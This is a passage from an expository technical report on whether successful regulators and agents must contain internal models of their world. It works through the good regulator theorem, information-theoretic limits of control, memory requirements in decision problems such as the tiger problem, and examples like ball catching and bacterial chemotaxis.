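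A short rule links the rock to these waves: a rock on the beach means a high wave at even times and a low one at odd times, and a rock on the seabed means the reverse. Someone who could read the rock's clock could use it to predict the waves, as one can predict tides with a watch and a note of the last high tide. Thobani argues that nobody could use this correspondence, because each group is an endless list of clock readings with nothing else in common. That may well be right for more complicated waves. The example still shows that a mapping between two systems is easy to find. Most of the knowledge about waves is in the rule for reading the rock, and the rock doesn't use that knowledge.

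Thobani proposes that a model's variables must yield predictions that represent variables in the target, and that a controller or a person must be able to use those predictions to succeed at something. He thinks a model may also have to work offline, at least to some degree. The integral controller comes close to meeting these requirements. It uses its running total to set the heating, and if someone unplugged the thermometer on a day of steady weather, the heating would stay correct until the weather changed. But the only prediction anyone could get from the total is that the disturbance will stay the same.

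Thobani cites work in psychology and robotics that uses one or both theorems as evidence that brains or robots need models, meaning things that can simulate possible futures. Neither theorem supports that conclusion, since things that simulate nothing can satisfy both.

### Models that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from these counterexamples and prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

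A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree each minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each minute the thermostat reads the new temperature and sets the heater on at 20°C or below, and off at 21°C or above. We want the room to stay between 19°C and 22°C. Consider these four combinations of heater and room:

(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 22).

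Each combination on the list leads to another on the list a minute later. For example, (on, 20) leads to (off, 21), which leads back to (on, 20). Virgo and colleagues call such a list a regulating set. It must contain at least one combination, the system must never leave it, and every combination in it must be acceptable. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

The observer uses the list to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the assigned belief is that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when it is off, 21°C or 22°C. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They must also change correctly over time. For example, if the heater is on, a minute of heating turns the belief "19 or 20" into "20 or 21". If the thermometer then reads 21, a perfect reasoner would believe "21". The thermostat switches the heater off, and the observer now assigns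 it the belief "21 or 22". This is vaguer than the evidence allows but not wrong, and Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget in this way. The theorem states that when the list is a regulating set, these beliefs are always consistent and the agent's goal is always satisfied according to them.

It also holds for a doorstop, which has only one state and so always has the same belief, that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with each clue to reflect what the clue rules out. They stress that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the system, and that another observer could choose a different goal or regulating set.

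Virgo and colleagues' theorem makes Conant and Ashby's claim that "every good regulator has a model" true without the restrictive assumptions. But Conant and Ashby wanted to tell designers and neuroscientists that anyone who builds a good regulator must build a model. Virgo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they are right not to, because their theorem runs in both directions. Having a regulating set and having suitable beliefs are two descriptions of the same fact, so the beliefs can't be a further requirement for success. The theorem therefore gives no information about whether regulation forces an agent to carry a model.

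It is more useful as a way of describing what we can learn from a regulator's state. The thermostat has two states, so it can have at most two different beliefs, and its state can carry at most one bit about the room, however we interpret it. A detective who must distinguish a thousand suspects needs at least ten bits. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between trivial and substantial models, but counting the beliefs that an agent's states can distinguish is an obvious place to start.

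### Information in the policy and in the state

Ruffini instead considers how much someone could learn about the world by studying the agent. He measures this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. In his sense, a regulator contains a model of the world if having the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. Under this definition the on/off thermostat does contain a model, because its rule reflects the fact that heaters warm rooms. Kennaway said this knowledge had stayed with the designer, but Ruffini's measure places it in the device, since an engineer could learn it by taking the device apart.

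Ruffini also argues that we can detect such a model from outside by comparing the system's output with the regulator on and with it off. Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the output's shortest description. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, then any particular pair of world and regulator that shares M bits of information has a probability of at most C · 2^(M−Δ) given the regulated output, where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator is very unlikely to have little information about the world.

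That seems too strong. A mute switch turns a radio's hiss, which might take millions of bits to describe, into silence, which takes hardly any. Yet the switch has a short description, so it can share only a few bits of information with anything. The formula gives this switch and radio a tiny probability only because silence on its own would be evidence for a much simpler world than one with a hissing radio in it, and anyone who has heard the hiss has already ruled that simpler world out.

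We can also learn about the world from the choices an agent's policy makes. If we offer tickets at various prices to an agent that kept the count of heads, the price at which it stops buying reveals its probability of another head. The counter set to 56 would reveal only that 56 heads are enough to buy at 55 cents. Richens and colleagues use "world model" in this sense when they recover approximate transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Recovering this information doesn't tell us what form it takes inside the agent, because a long list of correct answers would produce the same choices.

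The strictest sense concerns what the agent keeps in memory. Wentworth's later theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which deals with many possible tasks, concludes that the memory M must correspond one to one with the posterior. For any two records of observations x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(s | x) = P(s | x′) for every state s.

The count of heads passes this test. Storing only "buy" or "decline" fails, because it merges records that lead to different posteriors. The full list of flips also fails, because it keeps their order, which doesn't affect the posterior.

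This definition allows any one-to-one encoding, so an agent could store the number of tails, or a scrambled code number for each count. The memory also doesn't have to include the laws of the world. An agent that remembers 60 heads needs the rule (k + 1)/102 to turn that number into a probability, but the rule can be a part of the agent that observations never change.

### Four devices compared

Whether a device counts as having an internal model depends on the definition. The table shows how each definition classifies the on/off thermostat, the integral controller, a lookup table and a weather simulator. The lookup table is a printed list that shows, for each price and each possible record of flips, whether to buy. The simulator is a program that computes a forecast from today's measurements and controls nothing.

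| What makes it a model | Thermostat | Integral controller | Lookup table | Weather simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its action is a function of the system's state | Yes | Yes, once settled | Yes, if the record of flips is the system | Not applicable, as it regulates nothing |
| An observer can assign it consistent beliefs | Yes, two of them | Yes, one for each total | Only trivially, as the page never changes | Yes |
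| Someone could learn about the world from its policy or program | A little | A little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Its states follow the same law as the disturbance | No | Yes, for constant disturbances | No | Only roughly, and it cancels no disturbance |
| It yields predictions that someone can use | No | Barely | No, it lists actions | Yes |
| Its state corresponds one to one with the posterior | No | Only if the disturbance is constant and readings are exact | No, the evidence is in the record | Not if it gives a single forecast without probabilities |

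The rows run roughly from loose to strict, but the last three don't form a single scale. A simulator may be useful without containing a posterior, and a scrambled count of heads in a series of coin flips contains a posterior that is unusable without the code to unscramble it.

The lookup table is the hardest case to classify. Its answers contain as much information about the coin as a Bayesian's do, but the table is the same after 60 heads as after 40. The agent that consults it still has to remember the flips, or at least the count, so anything the agent has learned from this coin is in that memory.

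Wentworth's argument about rich sets of tasks is about memory in this way, and its conclusion uses the one-to-one sense. The result of Richens and colleagues uses the sense in which someone can recover information from the policy, so it would apply to a page of correct answers as well as to a simulator. In both cases we can calculate the amount of information in bits, but we can't calculate whether a spring or a running total "really" represents anything. This report will keep using "internal model" in the broad sense, and its strict form is a one-to-one correspondence with the posterior. The count of heads has the strict form, while the full record of flips is a model only in the broad sense, because it stores more information than is needed to compute the posterior.

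## How much information a decision problem demands

We can count the bits an agent uses at its action or in its memory. The count at the action is I(X;A), the mutual information between the state of the world X and the action A. The count in memory is log₂ of the number of distinct memory states the agent needs after its observations end and before its task arrives.

The two counts can differ greatly in either direction. A thermostat that sets its heater once a minute may send it half a million bits a year but store none of them. If the agent with the coin learns the ticket's price late, its answer carries at most one bit, but it has to store a count with 101 possible values.

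A task, or a set of tasks, has a low information requirement if the agent can choose optimally with far fewer bits than it would take to store its posterior, and a high one if the agent needs nearly as many.

### Regions of belief

In Thoma's boat example, whether to sail or stay depends only on whether the posterior probability is above or below the break-even point of 44%, and one bit can record that.

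Every decision problem divides the possible posteriors this way. An action's expected utility is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, so it is linear in them. The posteriors that give two actions equal expected utility therefore form a straight boundary, with one action better on each side, and the posteriors for which a given action is best form a single region with straight sides. With m actions there are at most m regions, and fewer if some action is never best, so log₂ m bits are enough to store everything the decision requires.

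Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, and each illness has its own drug, which does nothing for the other two. The possible posteriors fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If the three drugs are equally effective, the triangle splits into three regions that meet in the middle, with a different drug best in each. A doctor who only needs to choose a drug can forget the test results and store the name of the best drug, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

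Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that, for any prior, learning which of N regions contains the truth gives information equal to the entropy of the region's name. This entropy is log₂ N bits if the regions are equally probable and less otherwise, so the name can carry less information than the memory has room for.

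The coin example shows how the storage depends on the tasks the agent expects:

| What the agent may have to do | What it must keep | Memory states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any single flip | The full record | 2^100 | 100 |
| Accept or refuse a ticket at any price | The number of heads | 101 | 6.66 |
| The same, at any of ten prices (5, 15, … 95 cents) | Which two prices the ticket's value lies between | 11 | 3.46 |
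| The same, at 55 cents only | "Buy" or "decline" | 2 | 1 |

Each price adds one threshold to the line of possible probabilities, so N prices divide it into at most N + 1 regions. Once the prices separate all 101 counts, more prices don't require the agent to keep any more information. Whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 come within one count of this, because the agent can still merge 50 heads with a neighbouring count. After 50 heads the ticket is worth exactly 50 cents, so either choice is optimal at that price.

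The number of regions can grow faster when there are more possible states. For the patient with one of three illnesses, ten yes-or-no decisions correspond to up to ten lines across the triangle, which can divide it into 56 regions, or 5.8 bits. With enough states, each additional decision can require one more full bit.

The bits in the table measure storage, not information about the coin. Under the uniform prior, all 101 counts are equally probable, so the count has an entropy of 6.66 bits. But learning the count reduces uncertainty about the bias by only about 2.7 bits. The other 3.9 bits come from chance variation in the flips, since a coin with a bias of 0.6 might well give 55 heads or 65. The agent has to store the whole count because it can't separate this variation from the effect of the bias.

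Most of this storage also adds little to the agent's gain. When the price can fall anywhere between nothing and a dollar, storing the full count raises the average gain per offer from 12.5 cents to 16.6. Storing one bit, which records whether at least half of the flips were heads, raises it to 15.6 cents, and storing two bits, which record which quarter of the range the count is in, raises it to 16.3. An agent needs a lot of storage only if it must always make the best choice its evidence allows.

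### Information that reaches the action

Before he worked with Conant, Ashby studied how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose an unheated room can be at any whole number of degrees from 12°C to 20°C, and a heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. Adding 6 degrees at 12–14°C, 3 degrees at 15–17°C and none at 18–20°C always leaves the room at 18, 19 or 20°C, so the three settings reduce nine possible temperatures to three.

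No choice of settings could do better in this room. Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) applies when different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. A regulator with V responses can then divide the number of possible outcomes by at most V. The room starts with log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of variety, the heater can remove at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and 1.58 bits remain.

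A heater with three settings must also pick the right one, and for that it needs information about the room. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what this information can achieve:

ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X;A).

Here ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the fall in entropy between the initial state X and the final state Y. A blind policy is one whose actions don't depend on the state, such as always doing the same thing or tossing a coin. The blind term is the largest fall in entropy that a blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. It includes any fall that the environment produces by itself, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Each bit of information that the action carries about the state can reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond the blind term.

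The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* compares a policy that looks with a collection of policies that don't. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes some action a. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, p(x | a), and the outcomes are the same as if a blind policy had always taken a from that distribution. So on those occasions the entropy falls by no more than the blind term. Averaging over the actions gives

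H(X given A) − H(Y given A) ≤ ΔH(best blind policy).

Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty about the outcome on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y given A). The inequality therefore still holds when H(Y) replaces H(Y given A). Adding I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X given A), to both sides gives the theorem.

*Proof Explained*, an essay on the theorem, applies it to a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones:

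| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Least information the theorem can infer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The blind term, the most entropy a player can remove without looking, is one bit in this game. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal chances, a player who always entered 11111 would reduce the entropy from one bit to zero without looking. An observer who sees entropy fall by 2.17 bits can therefore infer only that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually used four.

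The theorem puts an upper limit on the benefit of information but doesn't guarantee any benefit. A player who saw all five digits and entered the opposite of each would have five bits of mutual information with the computer's string but would never match it.

*Proof Explained* also describes two ways to get a better estimate. One is to change the initial distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits always matches. This removes four bits of entropy, which shows that at least three bits of information reached the action. The other is to study the player in a harsher environment, where a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. A blind player can't reduce entropy from any starting point in that game, so the same test shows that all four bits reached the action.

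The harsher game also shows why the blind term has to cover every initial distribution. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal chances. A player who knows which string was picked will match it, removing one bit of entropy. A blind player can only guess, and the random output after a wrong guess raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits in final entropy between two players who start from the same distribution. The theorem still holds because its blind term also covers a start from a single known string, for which the best blind change is zero.

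*Do-Divergence* compares a policy with a blind version of itself that takes the same actions equally often but regardless of the state. The amount of information about the state that reaches the action limits how far the two sets of outcomes can diverge. If a policy always produces a result that its blind version produces with probability q, at least log₂(1/q) bits must have reached the action, however valuable the result is. This bound is exactly one bit in the game with two strings. It is 13.3 bits for a safe with a four-digit code, since a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

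### Information and reward

To include what the outcomes are worth, we can find the least information that allows a given expected utility:

R(U) = the smallest I(X;A) among policies whose expected utility is at least U.

This is a version of Shannon's rate–distortion function, which gives the fewest bits needed to send a message with no more than a given amount of error.

The simplest case has two equally likely states, with one right action in each. In an example from Touchette and Lloyd, a controller should flip a switch if it is on and leave it alone if it is off, but its sensor is wrong with probability e. Flipping the switch without sensing its state never reduces entropy, so the blind term is zero. The switch starts with one bit of entropy and ends with h(e), the entropy of an event with probability e. The controller therefore needs at least 1 − h(e) bits, which is exactly what the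 faulty sensor supplies. Being right 75% of the time takes 0.19 bits, 90% takes 0.53, 99% takes 0.92, and 100% takes one bit.

The boat decision has unequal stakes. At even odds and without further information, sailing is best, with an expected utility of 110. One bit, enough to learn whether the boat is seaworthy, would raise the expected utility to 150, because the person would sail only if it was. Half of that gain requires about 0.23 bits and three-quarters requires about 0.49, so the last quarter requires about as much information as the first three quarters. Among policies with an expected utility of 140, the one that requires the least information is to sail on a seaworthy boat 92% of the time and on an unsafe one 15% of the time.

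These figures count only the information that affects the action. In the guessing game, the player who sees four digits wins half the time and uses four bits. Another player might see the whole string, enter it half the time, and otherwise enter one of the other 31 strings at random. This player also wins half the time, but only 1.5 bits reach the action. The deliberate mistakes discard most of what the second player sees, so a low R(U) doesn't mean that a sensor that gathers that little information would be good enough.

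### Systems that drift away

The agents so far have acted once. An agent that must keep acting may need a steady supply of information, and the data-rate theorem of control theory gives the amount for unstable linear systems. Such a system has one or more modes, which are independent directions in which, without control, a deviation multiplies by a fixed factor λ at each step. A mode is unstable if |λ| is at least 1. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the classical result, a controller can stabilise the system over a noiseless channel if the channel's rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

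R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the unstable modes,

and no smaller capacity will do.

Suppose there is one mode with λ = 1.5. If the controller knows that the deviation lies within some interval, that interval is 1.5 times as wide one step later. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the deviation. To keep the uncertainty from growing, 2^R must be at least 1.5, so R must be at least log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585. A second mode with λ = 3 would add about 1.585 bits per step. A mode with λ = 0.5 would add nothing, because its deviations shrink without control.

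If every message must come from the same fixed list, stabilizing a single mode with growth factor a requires ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages, the smallest whole number greater than a. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that this number is both necessary and sufficient. For a = 1.5, this means two messages, or one bit per step.

When the disturbances are bounded, that bit can be just the sign of the deviation. Suppose the deviation X becomes 1.5X at each step, plus a disturbance between −1 and 1, minus the controller's correction. The controller subtracts 3 if X is positive and adds 3 if it is negative. If X starts between −4 and 4, then 1.5X lies between −6 and 6, and the correction brings it to between −3 and 3. The disturbance changes this by at most 1, so X is again between −4 and 4. The controller can therefore keep X in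 this range indefinitely, using one bit per step and no memory.

Memory becomes necessary if the disturbances are usually small but can occasionally be arbitrarily large, since a controller without memory couldn't bring X back after a huge one. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the sensor normally sends the sign of X, but on certain steps it uses its one bit to report whether X is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller widens the range repeatedly until it has found X, and then narrows it again. The controller has to remember the current range and its place in the schedule to interpret the bit.

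The classical theorem assumes that a sensor measures the state perfectly and that the only limit is the channel to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, put the limit in the sensor instead. They count the information about the unstable modes that each reading adds to earlier ones, and prove that its average rate must be at least the same sum of logarithms. More may be necessary if the posterior isn't bell-shaped. For example, a posterior with two narrow peaks far apart would have low entropy, but a controller that aimed between the peaks would be far off whichever peak the state was in.

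Many real systems are not linear. Touchette and Lloyd's letter considers a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow by a factor of 2^λ per step whatever the controller does. To hold such a system within a small interval, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step, so the lower bound is again the logarithm of the growth factor. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) gives more general bounds. It finds a rate below which no controller can keep the average cost bounded over ever longer periods, and proves that a rate a few bits above a modest minimum is enough.

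These results help explain why a thermostat can be so simple. A room left alone drifts towards the outside temperature and stays near it, so its temperature is a stable mode. The thermostat needs information only to keep the room more comfortable than it would be if left alone. Someone balancing a broom on their hand needs a constant supply of information just to keep it from falling.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its world

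A policy can also carry information about how the world works. Harwood and colleagues take the world's transition probabilities as the unknown X and measure how much an observer would learn about them from being told which policy is optimal.

The world has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. The agent always sees the current state, has no memory, and follows a deterministic policy, which is a list of one action per state. Its reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. Its policy maximizes either the total reward over a fixed period, a total in which later rewards count for less, or the long-run average reward. If the period is a single step, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state. Before learning the policy, the observer considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely.

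There are m^n such policies, so choosing one is a single decision problem with m^n actions. By the argument about regions, the choice can carry at most log₂(m^n) bits. Harwood and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always carries exactly that much:

I(X;Π) = n log₂ m, where Π is the optimal policy.

The proof has to show that the regions don't overlap and are equally large. The regions would overlap in worlds where two policies tie for best. The difference in value between two policies is a type of smooth function of the transition probabilities that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two policies, Harwood and colleagues construct a world in which one does better, so the difference isn't zero everywhere and ties have probability zero.

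The argument that all m^n regions are equally large relies on swapping actions. Suppose the best policy in some world presses a red button in one state. If the red and blue buttons exchanged effects in that state, the best policy would press blue there instead. Swaps like this match the worlds where one policy is best with the worlds where another is best, without changing their volume.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy carries 20 · log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. A full description of the world takes 1,900 numbers, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 transition probabilities that must add up to one, which leaves 19 free. The policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each of these numbers. It specifies the best action in every state, but not where that action leads or how much worse the others are.

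The figure of exactly 46 bits holds for any prior that is unchanged when the actions swap labels, but real actions often have known effects. For example, most people who get into an unfamiliar car already know which pedal is the accelerator. If an observer knew the best action in half of the states and nothing about the rest, the policy would add only 23 bits. A deterministic policy of this kind adds at most n log₂ m bits under any prior. The observer must also know what the agent is rewarded for, since the same list of actions could be optimal in a different world with a different reward.

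Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires, and they make no claim about how an agent stores that model. A printed list of 20 actions would be enough, like the lookup table for the coin. An agent that had explored this world and would only ever pursue one known reward could forget everything except such a list. If the reward might change, the agent would need other lists, or enough knowledge of the transitions to work them out.

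### What the bits leave out

None of these measures includes the computation needed to find the right action. Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, and naming a move takes fewer than eight bits because no position has more than 218 legal moves. A beginner may still have no idea which move a champion would choose. In Shannon's theory, there is no uncertainty about anything that follows from the data, even if it would take a thousand years to work out. Harwood and colleagues likewise set aside whether an agent could find its optimal policy in practice.

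The measures also leave out knowledge built into the agent's rules. The controller that always corrects by 3 receives one bit per step, but 3 works only because deviations grow by half at each step and disturbances never exceed 1. Someone had to know both facts or find the number by trial and error.

Saving memory can increase the computation an agent must do early on. An agent that stores only the name of a region must work out which region its posterior is in before it discards the data. An agent that keeps the 46-bit list must already have solved for the best action in every state. One that keeps all 1,900 transition probabilities can put off that calculation until it knows its reward, but must repeat it for each new reward.

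## Problems that a shortcut solves exactly or nearly so

An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening loses 1 point and gives a hint about the tiger's side that is right 85% of the time. Opening the reward's door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Opening either door starts a new round, with the tiger again equally likely to be on either side.

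Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, used this problem to study agents that never see the state of the world directly. It seems to require a Bayesian who updates a posterior after every hint. But suppose the agent has heard L hints for the left and R for the right. By Bayes' rule,

P(left) / P(right) = (0.85^L · 0.15^R) / (0.15^L · 0.85^R) = (0.85/0.15)^(L−R).

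The posterior depends only on L − R, the number of hints for the left minus the number for the right. Five hints for the left and three for the right give the same posterior as two for the left and none for the right.

After one hint, the agent is 85% sure of the tiger's side. Opening the other door would then give an average reward of 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5. With a lead of two hints, the agent is 97% sure, and the average reward for opening rises to about 6.7. The table shows the results of always waiting for a given lead before opening a door, counting each hint and each opening as one step.

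| Lead before opening | Chance of being right | Average payoff of opening | Average number of hints | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 0.63 |

With only one tiger and no hurry, waiting for a lead of three would be better, since it gains 5.2 after subtracting the penalty for hints, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. But in a repeated game, time spent on one tiger delays the next reward, so a lead of two is best. Kaelbling and colleagues reached the same rule for an agent that values later rewards less than earlier ones.

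A counter with five positions, from −2 to +2, can follow this rule. It starts at 0, moves up one for each hint that the tiger is on the left, and moves down one for each hint that it is on the right. The agent listens at −1, 0 and +1. It opens the right-hand door at +2 and the left-hand door at −2, and resets the counter after opening either door. This is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory states and rules that determine the action and the next state. It performs as well as an agent that calculates every probability.

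Kaelbling and colleagues derived the rule by computing the best plan for every possible belief with one step left, then two, and so on, using the true payoffs and the true reliability of the hints. The plan reached its final form at 56 steps left. They could then turn it into a loop that, like the thermostat's rule, runs without the model its designers used.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald had already studied this kind of stopping rule during the Second World War, as a way to inspect military supplies without testing more items than necessary. His sequential test compares two hypotheses. For each observation, it divides the probability under one hypothesis by the probability under the other and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The test stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. For the tiger, each hint adds or subtracts log(0.85/0.15), so the total is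 the net count multiplied by that constant.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that stops at a lead of two picks the wrong side 3% of the time and uses 2.7 hints on average. An agent that always took three hints and followed the majority would be wrong 6.1% of the time. Taking five hints would lower the error rate to 2.7%, but would use nearly twice as many hints as stopping at a lead of two.

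One number can be enough even if the agent also controls what evidence it gathers. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), a person can divide their attention between evidence for one answer and evidence for the other, and looking longer lowers their payoff. The best division and the decision to stop depend only on the person's current belief, which is the probability they assign to one of the answers.

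The simple count works only if every hint is equally reliable. If some hints were right 85% of the time and others 60%, the agent would have to give the more reliable hints more weight. And if the tiger sometimes changed sides between hints, older hints would have to count for less, as older flips would for a coin whose bias changes as it wears down.

### When the penalty rises

The counter's five positions correspond one to one with the five posteriors the agent can reach, which give a 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% or 97% chance that the tiger is on the left. The counter is therefore an internal model by the strict definition. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, the counter should wait for a lead of four, but it still opens a door at a lead of two and loses 20.5 on average each time.

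The counter's posterior is as accurate as before, but the counter has no way to combine it with a new penalty, because its designer connected the position +2 directly to the right-hand door. An agent with the same five positions could do better if it also had the probability for each position and the formula 10p − 1,000(1 − p). It could then calculate that opening at a lead of two loses on average. But it would need four more positions to track leads of up to four in either direction.

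The rigid counter is a hard case for anyone who equates having a model with being flexible. The strict definition applies only to what the agent remembers, so it can't distinguish the counter from an agent that can use the same memory for a different task. The counter contains the posterior but is still a shortcut, because the posterior isn't in a form it can reuse.

### Why arriving evidence takes more memory

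To make a single choice, an agent needs to remember only which region its posterior is in. In the tiger problem with one step left, the agent should open the left door if the chance that the tiger is on the left is below 10%, open the right door if it is above 90%, and listen if it is in between.

With two steps left, the best plan always starts with listening, whatever the agent believes. If it opened a door first, a new round would begin with only one step left, which is too few to do anything but listen. So the first choice requires no memory. Yet Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best two-step plan differs across five regions of belief, with boundaries at 2%, 39%, 61% and 98%. An agent that is 55% sure the tiger is on the left and one that is 70% sure should both listen first. If both hear a hint for the left, the first becomes 87% sure and should listen again, but the second becomes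 93% sure and should open the right-hand door.

An agent can therefore merge two posteriors only if they require the same action now and after every possible sequence of later observations. In the coin example, at a price of 55 cents, one bit is enough once the flips are over, but until then the agent must remember how many more heads it needs. Even if it merges all the counts that already settle the answer, it needs 46 memory states partway through, or about 5.5 bits.

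The agent needs more memory when the evidence is weaker. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability of the hints from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait for a lead of five, which takes eleven memory states instead of five. They also note that some problems that go on forever, including some with only two states of the world, can't be solved optimally with any finite number of memory states. In those problems, the best policy has to keep a count that can grow without limit.

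### Catching a ball

A baseball fielder could work out where a ball will land from its speed, angle and spin, and from the wind. The fielder can also reach the ball without knowing any of these, by watching it and running so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at it rises at a constant rate.

Suppose the ball lands after T seconds and travels at a horizontal speed u, and ignore air resistance. At time t its height above the fielder's eyes is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For someone standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle is the height divided by the distance:

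tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u.

The time remaining cancels, so the tangent rises steadily. For a ball that travels 15 metres in 3 seconds, the tangent rises by 0.98 every second. Someone 2 metres too close to the thrower would see it rise by 1.23 in the first second and 2.04 in the next, while someone 2 metres too far back would see it rise by 0.82 and then 0.58. The fielder backs up if the rise is speeding up and moves forward if it is slowing down. The tangent also rises steadily for a fielder who runs straight towards the landing place at a constant speed and arrives at the same time as the ball, so the fielder doesn't need to get there early and wait.

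Psychologists have disagreed about whether people use rules like this or predict the ball's path. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) addressed this by computing what a good catcher would do. Their simulated catcher has a rough model of how balls fly, but its vision is less accurate when the ball is away from the centre of its gaze, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each step it plans the movements that should bring it to the ball with the least effort and uncertainty, makes the first movement, then plans again.

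Belousov and colleagues tested their simulated catcher under conditions taken from an experiment with people. The ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds, and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher's path fitted all four rules that researchers had proposed for human fielders. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose at a nearly constant rate, and the horizontal direction from the catcher to the ball stayed within about 5 degrees of constant. The rules fitted about as well when all the distances were doubled.

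The shortcuts stopped matching the best catcher's behavior when the ball was too fast to reach by running sideways or backwards. The best catcher then turned away from the ball and ran forwards at full speed, relying on a prediction while it couldn't see the ball. In general, reacting was best when the ball's flight was hard to predict and the catcher could watch it continuously. Predicting was best when uncertainty was low and the reaction time was a substantial part of the flight.

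The simulated catcher held a posterior and a model of the ball's flight even when its movements matched the gaze rules. The result shows that a reactive rule and a planner can have nearly the same policy in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show which of them people use. People do seem to predict in some related tasks. Belousov and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked ahead to where a thrown tennis ball would bounce.

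### Climbing a chemical gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by alternating between swimming straight for about a second and tumbling into a new direction. It is too small to reliably measure differences in a chemical's concentration along its own body, so it compares concentrations over time. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has just risen, it tends to swim for longer before tumbling. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

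Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, calculated how fast a cell can climb a gradient given how much information it receives. In shallow gradients the maximum speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell needs four times the information to go twice as fast. To measure the information rate, they fixed cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, and tracked an enzyme that controls tumbling. They used 442 cells to measure the response and 262 to measure the random variation in the enzyme's activity. To measure speed, they filmed other cells swimming in gradients.

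In the steepest gradient, where the concentration rose by about half per millimetre, the measurements imply that cells received about 0.035 bits per second. A hint once a second that is right 61% of the time would give as much information. To be certain whether it was swimming the right way, a cell would need a full bit for each swim. The cells nevertheless moved up this gradient at nearly 8% of their swimming speed. Across all the gradients, they reached about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had.

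The cell needs very little memory. In Mattingly and colleagues' model, the best response depends only on how fast the concentration is changing at that moment. A real cell has to estimate this rate from molecules that arrive at random, so it must combine evidence over time. The enzyme responds to a change within a fraction of a second, and the response fades over about ten seconds. The fading response serves as the cell's memory, as the counter does for the tiger agent.

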